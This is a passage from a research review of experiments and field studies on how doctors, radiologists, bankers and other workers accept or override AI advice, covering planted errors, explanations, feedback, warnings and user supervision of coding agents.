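In most experiments, models err too rarely for researchers to measure precisely how often people resist wrong advice. Researchers can solve this by inserting errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Half received ChatGPT's original recommendations, and half received a version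 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could consult the recommendations or ignore them.

The doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. For the leading diagnosis alone, the gap was 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases. If the harm fell entirely on the three altered cases, reasoning scores on those dropped by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

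The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap compares flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals includes that comparison for diagnostic AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong recommendations made these professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

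A later trial tested whether a better cue would help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

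This fits the logic of overriding, because the traffic light varied from case to case and could mark particular answers as doubtful, while the benchmark figure was the same for every case. The trial can't separate their effects, since the same doctors received both. It may also overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When a model makes a natural mistake, other models trained on similar text may make it too, and the light could stay green.

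### Do explanations help?

An explanation of a model's answer might expose faulty reasoning or make a mistake more persuasive. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a simple text classifier. Highlighting the words behind each prediction seemed to help people accept correct advice, but not reject wrong advice. When people were wrong at first and the classifier was right, they switched to its answer 29.6% of the time without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. When they were right at first and the classifier was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time without highlights and 69.5% with them, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

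*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off with explanations that included examples. They raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed only the important features, but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25% compared with no explanation.

The most favourable result comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

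| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the text accompanying the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. For the list, the figures concern the top diagnosis.

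Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors, but this holds only in comparison with the list. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the reasoning helped mainly by increasing acceptance of right diagnoses, some of which came with faulty explanations. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), but the radiologists' advantage from seeing the reasoning persisted after the researchers adjusted for this. None of the groups did better than the model alone.

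The list did worst at preventing errors, even though it resembles the way doctors work through alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a doctor who sees five named diagnoses takes the list as complete and stops considering others. A compliance officer who receives a tidy list of requirements could make the same mistake.

The used-car experiment had similar results to the hotel-review experiment. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not detectably change how often people overrode wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues argue that such explanations describe how the system reached its answer but give the user no new facts about the car. A worker needs something to compare the answer with, such as the scan or the statute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence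 reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have looked at more evidence.

In the same experiment, how much people said they relied on the advice accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. An employer who surveys staff about their trust in a tool will therefore learn little about how often they follow its advice.

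### Experience and time pressure

Experts should be better at resisting wrong advice because they have more knowledge to check it against. The clearest evidence on this comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

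| Experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown the benefit of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the used-car experiment, people who knew more about cars were also more likely to override wrong advice.

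Experience made less difference in the CORA study, where average accuracy improved at every level of seniority. The results are compatible because most of CORA's advice was correct, so average accuracy mainly reflected how people responded to correct advice.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and underuse good advice. In a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed most of the improvement it could have offered. This is consistent with the mammogram result, because a doctor can reject good advice on one case and accept bad advice on the next, as the CORA study shows.

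The effect of time pressure is harder to judge from these experiments, because Chanda, Spitzer, Mishra and their colleagues did not randomly give some participants less time than others. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted their results for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers, which reduced the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over no AI from 12.2 to 4.6 points. This adjustment doesn't show how time pressure affects decisions, because reading an explanation takes time, and that time may be how the explanation helps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* provides indirect evidence that effort matters. It reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check, and a worker with ten minutes left before a deadline will find more answers hard to check.

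### What short tasks leave out

Most randomised trials of diagnostic advice use written cases instead of live consultations, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The doctor can't examine the patient, order a test or wait a day to see whether the fever drops. These are some of the best ways to find out that a model is wrong, so the trials may exaggerate overreliance. But participants also have no other work to do during the trial, which may make them more careful than usual.

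*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, did not detect the copying that laboratory results might lead people to expect. Researchers trained software to identify which doctors' notes came from chatbot-assisted consultations, and it did little better than chance. This suggests that doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they recognised its errors, which may have been few.

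The share of wrong advice in these trials also differs from that in normal work. The two trials with doctors trained in AI included errors in half of the cases, and Dratsch and colleagues included them in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten. Audits of AI-written clinical notes have found far lower error rates per sentence. People who see an error once a week may check less carefully than people who see one every few minutes, and trust also changes as people gain experience with a tool. A 14-point loss in a trial therefore can't be converted into a number of misdiagnoses per year.

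It also doesn't transfer directly to law, where a lawyer can often open the cited case and read it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds only limited work on whether the measures hold up across fields. The measures also leave out cases where the person and the model were both wrong at first. This happened in 44 of the CORA decisions, and the doctor found the right answer in none of them. CORA gave one fixed answer, but a professional using a chatbot can ask follow-up questions, which might correct some of these shared mistakes or make them more convincing.

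Finally, participants in these experiments know what they have to decide, whereas Purolea's owner had no answer about process validation to accept or override. To study that kind of failure, researchers would have to remove a requirement from otherwise correct documents and count how many reviewers ask for it.

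## Experiments on learning: feedback, warnings and practice

Experiments on advice usually last an hour or two, but workers use the same model for months. In that time they could learn when to rely on it, if they find out when it was right.

### Good and bad advisers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending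 on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adviser always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
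| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. The record made no detectable difference without feedback, and the 10-point gap in favour of the bad adviser in experiment 3 could easily be due to chance.

Experiment 3 is the most informative because the researchers assigned feedback at random. They also made the fifth question a harder test. Participants had felt unsure about that question in the first two experiments, but here they had already answered it correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer, so everyone should have kept their own. Among participants who received feedback, 79% did so if the adviser had been wrong on the first four questions, but only 33% did if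 it had been right on all four. Feedback had taught them how reliable the adviser was, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. The adviser that had been right four times misled 67% of participants who knew its record and 38% of those who did not. A hospital tool that has been right for weeks could mislead its users in the same way.

Participants also began with a lot of trust in the adviser. In experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. When participants and their adviser disagreed on the first question, participants switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the other person's 50% of the time. In experiment 1, acceptance of the half-right adviser's answers fell from 77% to 54% over the first four questions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in models after errors but gain little after successes. The claim about successes is less certain,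 given the gap between 67% and 38% in experiment 3. In a follow-up comparison in experiment 4, a good record also raised acceptance of the model's answers from 74% to 90%.

Participants without feedback did notice some errors. In experiment 2, when an adviser disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong adviser as wrong more often. Yet on the fifth question they followed both advisers equally. People may need outside confirmation of their doubts about an answer before they start to doubt its source.

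The experiments have clear limits. Each participant had five short conversations in a single session and earned nothing extra for being right. The first three experiments used undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth, with older adults recruited online, had no group without feedback, so the finding that people fail to learn without feedback comes only from students. The model was also instructed to defend false answers, whereas a model that misreads a drug label is not following such an instruction. On the other hand, an adviser that is wrong four times in a row should be much easier to catch than a commercial product that is wrong occasionally.

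### How much one error should change a belief

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compared people's learning with a standard formula. Let p₀ be a person's first estimate of how often an AI is right, and S the number of cases that this estimate is worth to them. After c right answers and f wrong ones, the estimate should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who expects a model to be right 80% of the time, and gives that estimate the weight of ten cases, should raise it to 82% (9/11) after a right answer and lower it to 73% (8/11) after a wrong one. When a person expects a model to be right, an error should change their estimate more than a success does, so a rational learner would show some of the pattern that Jones and colleagues found.

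The data came from 240 people who each completed 30 tasks in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images. After every task they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of cases. When it did change, it moved by about as much as the formula predicts. Estimates were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. Biswas and colleagues warn that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, because people may round. Someone whose estimate rose from 80% to 82%, for example, might still report 80%.

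### Why high-stakes work teaches so little

The same formula shows what happens when errors go unnoticed. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the worker from the example above notices only three of the ten errors. The worker reasons correctly but counts the seven missed errors as successes, for a total of 97, and so estimates that the model is right about 95% of the time. With full feedback, the estimate would have been 89%.

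Feedback can also arrive late or never. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that physicians often never learn how their diagnoses turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the result of an investment. Purolea's owner did not learn that process validation was missing until inspectors told her. Even when the outcome is known, it may have several causes. A patient can get worse on the right treatment, and a client can lose a case for reasons unrelated to the research. Workers learn even less from overrides, because a lawyer who discards a correct argument seldom finds out that it would have worked.

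*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which reports the original experiment behind the 30-task data, notes that users of many popular AI applications soon find out whether the AI was right. Some professional work also gives quick feedback. A lawyer can check in seconds whether a cited case exists, and so learn how often a model invents cases, but learns little from these checks about how often it misdescribes real ones.

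### Expressed uncertainty

Software companies and employers have tried to make up for missing feedback with warnings, explanations and other aids. An aid works if it lowers workers' acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) reviews the evidence, focusing especially on tools that an organisation offers under its own name, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's search assistant. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in its summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion, so when an aid reduced reliance, it was often unclear whether people had found the errors or had just become warier. Few studies examined real organisations' tools.

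The most obvious aid is for the model to show how sure it is, in words, as a percentage or by marking doubtful parts of the text. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a high certainty score and 46.5% of those with a low one. But the researchers had chosen cases in which high certainty was as common among wrong verdicts as among right ones, so the score gave no indication of whether a verdict was correct. A model that is confidently wrong would mislead people in the same way.

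Accurate expressions of uncertainty are more useful. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when explanations were worded to match the model's internal confidence. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance when people looked up facts.

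Marking the uncertain parts of an answer has been less successful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marks on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors. Marks on the relations between items in an answer had the side effect of reducing how many links people clicked and how many web searches they made. People apparently used the marks instead of checking, which is risky because a model can be wrong about which parts are doubtful. In a 400-person experiment by Bo and colleagues, as summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, highlighting uncertain tokens reduced overreliance in some tasks but generally did not improve people's choice of which answers to trust.

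### When the model declines to answer

Abstention prevents some wrong answers, and it might also change how people treat the answers that remain. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with 455 adults who made eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw an AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision. It declined to advise the other group on two of the middle four, after an introduction that presented this as a deliberate policy. Participants never learned which answers were right. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

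| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (top 30% or so) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention by the AI raised acceptance of its advice by 15 points among self-rated experts. Acceptance fell slightly among the others, but this could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have stopped the experts from losing interest. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always advised, and rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes abstained.

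Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because experts must work to assess each recommendation that conflicts with their own view. Experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this reduction raised acceptance by only 2.3 points, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

The experiment can't show whether abstention helps people tell right advice from wrong, because all the advice was right. The AI also abstained at random, whereas if a real model declined hard questions, users would learn something from each refusal and the answers it did give would be more reliable. The result still matters for the design of professional tools, since experts often reject good advice. But professionals who become more receptive to advice may also accept the remaining errors.

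### Explanations and sources

Explanations tend to make people accept more of a model's answers, both right and wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of explanations on 308 American adults, using factual questions that fewer than half of people could answer. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

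| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people much less inclined to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers, the share who said they were likely to ask one fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but adding an explanation reversed most of that drop.

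People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. Checking explanations for contradictions may therefore help workers catch some errors. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and better models probably contradict themselves less.

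Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Those who clicked were right more often when the model was wrong (37.0% against 24.2%), but most of them still answered wrongly. The researchers had found the links to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, which makes them better than many that a worker will see. As the study of physicians and citations showed, a source that only seems to support an answer can make a wrong one more convincing.

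People look at evidence more readily when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues put two documents behind buttons on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Overall, participants used 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, a much wider gap than in the experiment with links. The documents alone can't be credited with the wider gap because the experiments differ in too many ways. Every participant had the documents, so there was no group without them for comparison. Participants could also choose to do more research instead of using the verdict, which made caution easy.

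Warren and colleagues' explanations did no detectable harm to reliance, whether they supported the verdict or described the AI's uncertainty. But participants who received an explanation were less likely to open every document (55–57%, compared with 83% of those without one). For a compliance tool, this suggests showing the relevant passage of the regulation beside the answer and keeping the model's commentary short.

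### Standing disclaimers

Most chatbots carry a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence for such notices weak and mixed. In a randomised trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another experiment, warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI, but specific false statements from an AI influenced them as much as before.

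Jones and colleagues also told participants in their first two experiments that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. Despite this warning, 89% of participants in experiment 2 followed an adviser that had already been wrong four times. Everyone received the warning, so its effect is unknown.

A notice that never changes can't show users which answers to doubt. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of finance and medicine, suggests that people may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, or take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Organisations may add to the problem by advertising the same tool as reliable. A disclaimer may not protect them legally. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on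 its website.

More specific warnings seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail improved both error detection and reliance in three fields. For example, a lawyer warned that a tool often misses exceptions in later sections of a statute would know what to look for. However, no study in the review tested whether people are more suspicious of riskier subject areas or types of content.

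### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people stop and think. An early experiment on nutrition decisions found that such techniques can reduce overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues caution that they can lower reliance on all advice, good or bad, without making people better at telling the two apart.

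People can still be swayed by advice after giving their own answer. All the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had answered every question before they received any advice, and so had the physicians in the citation study. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the influence of AI advice on participants who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. On average, their final estimates lay about halfway between their initial estimates and the AI's, so someone who had estimated 40% and then saw 60% would typically settle near 50%. Participants gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure.

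Moving halfway towards a model's estimate can be sensible, because the average of two independent estimates is often better than either. It becomes a problem when people move as far towards a bad estimate as a good one. Recording people's unaided first answers still helps an employer see how often the model changed their minds, and a later check can show whether those changes were for the better.

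A related idea is to show people the evidence before the AI's verdict, in the hope that they will learn to judge the evidence themselves. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which 552 American adults practised checking ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without AI. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and their estimated performance was slightly worse. The AI had always been right during practice, so the trial doesn't show whether seeing the evidence first helps people resist a wrong answer.

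### Training courses

Training has the best evidence of improving judgement among students. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students worked on science tasks with a language model. Those who had attended a workshop accepted 51.5% of the vague prompts the researchers suggested, compared with 79.2% for untrained students. When they used a vague prompt, trained students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for untrained students. Trained students also judged the correctness of the model's answers more accurately, but this advantage depended on the prompt, because a clear prompt helped them much more than it helped untrained students.

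The workshop seems to have taught participants some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, along with better habits for getting answers they can check. It is unclear whether these gains last or would carry over to a drug safety department. The trial in Pakistan showed that flawed advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training.

Many courses measure their success by asking people what they know. This is a poor substitute for testing them, because someone can understand how a model works without being able to spot its next error. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a model in training. Afterwards they scored 55.2 on a self-reported measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but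 no better at resisting the adviser. A liking for effortful thinking predicted resistance better.

### Sources of feedback at work

An employer could create some of the feedback that ordinary work lacks, for example by logging every error that anybody finds and sharing the log with everyone who uses the tool. Each entry would record the task, the kind of error and how it was found. None of the experiments above tested this, though Cabrera and colleagues' results indirectly support it, because a good log would let an employer write the kind of specific warning that helped in their experiments. But a log, like Charlotin's database, contains only the errors that somebody caught, and it goes out of date when the vendor changes the model.

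Mixing known-answer cases into ordinary work would fill some of these gaps. For example, a colleague could remove the pregnancy warning from one of the drug summaries a pharmacist reviews that day, and the pharmacist would learn that something was missing right after deciding whether to approve it. Jones and colleagues and Biswas and colleagues both tested immediate feedback on known answers, but in sessions made up entirely of such cases rather than during a working day, when people have other things to attend to and don't expect a test.

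If half of the test cases contain errors, workers may come to distrust a tool that is usually right. If the planted errors are more obvious than the model's real ones, workers will learn to catch the wrong kind of error. The feedback should also explain how workers could have spotted the error. Participants who learned only that their adviser had a good record accepted its first false answer two thirds of the time. The test cases must stay out of real patients' records.

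Workers can also learn from each other, for example by judging the same output separately and then comparing notes. If two reviewers disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, and both have a reason to open the source. The experiments above did not test this either. Comparing notes might provide the outside confirmation that Jones and colleagues' participants seemed to need, but agreement would prove little if the same fluent text had persuaded both reviewers.

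Logs and comparisons make people's use of AI visible, which can change how they behave. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on an AI's recommendations when a personnel evaluator could see their reliance. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that unobserved workers accepted. An employer who uses such records to judge staff may therefore teach them to reject good advice or keep quiet about the errors they find.

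## Workplace observation: what workers check and what they stop checking

In real jobs, workers have deadlines to meet and patients waiting, and the errors they encounter occur naturally rather than being planted by researchers. To study how workers handle a model's output in these conditions, researchers use software logs, surveys, interviews and field trials in which some staff get a tool and others don't. They have studied software engineers far more often than lawyers or drug safety staff, partly because engineers started using AI agents first.

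### Alerts in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool used at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Each time the clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o reads it and the software shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can leave the decision unchanged. The clinician decides first and the model looks for mistakes, whereas with an AI scribe the clinician checks what the model wrote.

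Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The two groups handled 39,579 visits (the paper's abstract says 39,849).

At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. But the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda made the software faster, asked staff to write their notes during the visit, appointed coaches, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to about 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

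Physicians who didn't know which group a record came from then looked for errors in a sample of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. In the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which could be due to chance. The model stayed the same, so its warnings probably needed the other changes to have much effect. Penda made several changes at once, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

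The benefit to patients is less certain. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The physicians' ratings may also favor the tool, because clinicians who had it wrote longer notes, and a reviewer who sees only the record may mistake fuller notes for better care. The median visit was also longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

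An unresolved alert isn't necessarily an override. The clinician may have missed it, dismissed it without reading it or rejected it for a good reason. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. The physicians' ratings give some idea of how often the alerts were right:

| Final alert for that part of the visit | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
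|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The table includes the clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Red alerts were clearly informative, but the physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses that ended in red. A clinic that reduced its rate of unresolved alerts to zero would therefore teach staff to abandon some correct decisions. The physicians also found an error in a third of the treatments that ended in green. These percentages are approximate, because two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

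Staff filed seven safety reports about patients in the group with the tool. Korom and colleagues judged that following the tool's warnings would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in three of those cases. One of the three was an infant with low oxygen levels, who died. The tool had produced several red alerts, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the rollout, when alerts didn't always appear. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they could review only reported cases.

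### Overrides by bankers and loan officers

Field experiments in finance come closer to measuring overrides, but they mostly concern older kinds of AI. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank, using a neural network that predicts whether a borrower will default on a personal loan. The network isn't a language model and can't invent a source. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten past loans, saw the network's risk rating and then made a final recommendation on whether to invest.

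The bankers' final recommendations matched the network's in 70% of the 270 cases. Some bankers would have agreed with it anyway, but agreement rose after they saw its rating. Their recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the network's, a difference that could be due to chance, so overriding the network had no detectable effect on accuracy.

The researchers then gave the advice to 137 of the bank's customers, according to HEC Paris. Customers followed the advice more closely when they were told that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. They followed it just as closely when the bank presented it as the banker's own. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made people more comfortable with the advice but didn't make them expect it to be more accurate. The customers gained because the advice was better than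 their own first choices, but with bad advice, the same reassurance would have cost them money. A client who sees a lawyer's signature on a brief may likewise feel safer whether or not the lawyer found any errors.

Overrides can improve decisions when they respond to something specific. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more accurate. The useful overrides came mainly when the factors seemed to contradict one another. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Overriding an AI too often may also hurt investors. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites data from an AI-powered investment adviser, where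 more user intervention was associated with lower risk-adjusted returns. That is only a correlation, and restless investors might have done badly without any adviser.

These results fit the mathematical argument that overriding a model helps only when there is a particular reason to doubt its answer. Lu's finding may not fully apply to language models. The loan algorithm's factors were signals from the model itself, whereas a chatbot's explanation is additional generated text, which can be consistent but false.

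Some experts give an algorithm's predictions almost no weight. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised field experiment in college admissions and found that arbitrary variation in the predictions hardly affected the experts' decisions. This protects applicants from that arbitrariness, but it also means the experts will gain little when the algorithm is right.

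### From approving steps to watching for trouble

An agent may take dozens of actions to complete one task, so a worker has to decide how closely to monitor them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, the program asks the user to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users can turn off these requests, and they can interrupt the program at any time.

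As people gain experience, they more often let the agent run without manual approval, and they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

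Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. A new user who approves every action can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The company takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring.

That explanation is plausible, but interruptions would rise even if supervision got slightly worse. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 12 of every 100 turns:

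| | Approves every step | Lets the agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes rejected before the action | 5 | 0 |
| Mistakes stopped by interrupting | 5 | 9 |
| Mistakes missed | 2 | 3 |

In this invented example, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, as they do in the logs, while the worker misses more mistakes. With different numbers, the worker could miss fewer mistakes, especially if approving hundreds of harmless actions had become a reflex. It's impossible to tell from the logs whether workers miss more or fewer mistakes, because the logs don't include the ones nobody noticed.

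The increase in interruptions among experienced users is also modest, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which draws on the same data. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others happened because the agent was slow or because the user already had enough to continue alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

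The figures also do not track a fixed group of people over time. They cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the program very heavily. These users may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, as one would hope when a tool improves, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Across the company's customers, however, human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications, and some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

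Workers can catch errors by watching an AI only if the errors are visible, as they often are in software. At Purolea, process validation was missing, but the owner had no visible sign of a problem that would prompt an interruption. Nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's customer data were for software engineering, so the habits in these logs developed in a field where many errors are easy to notice.

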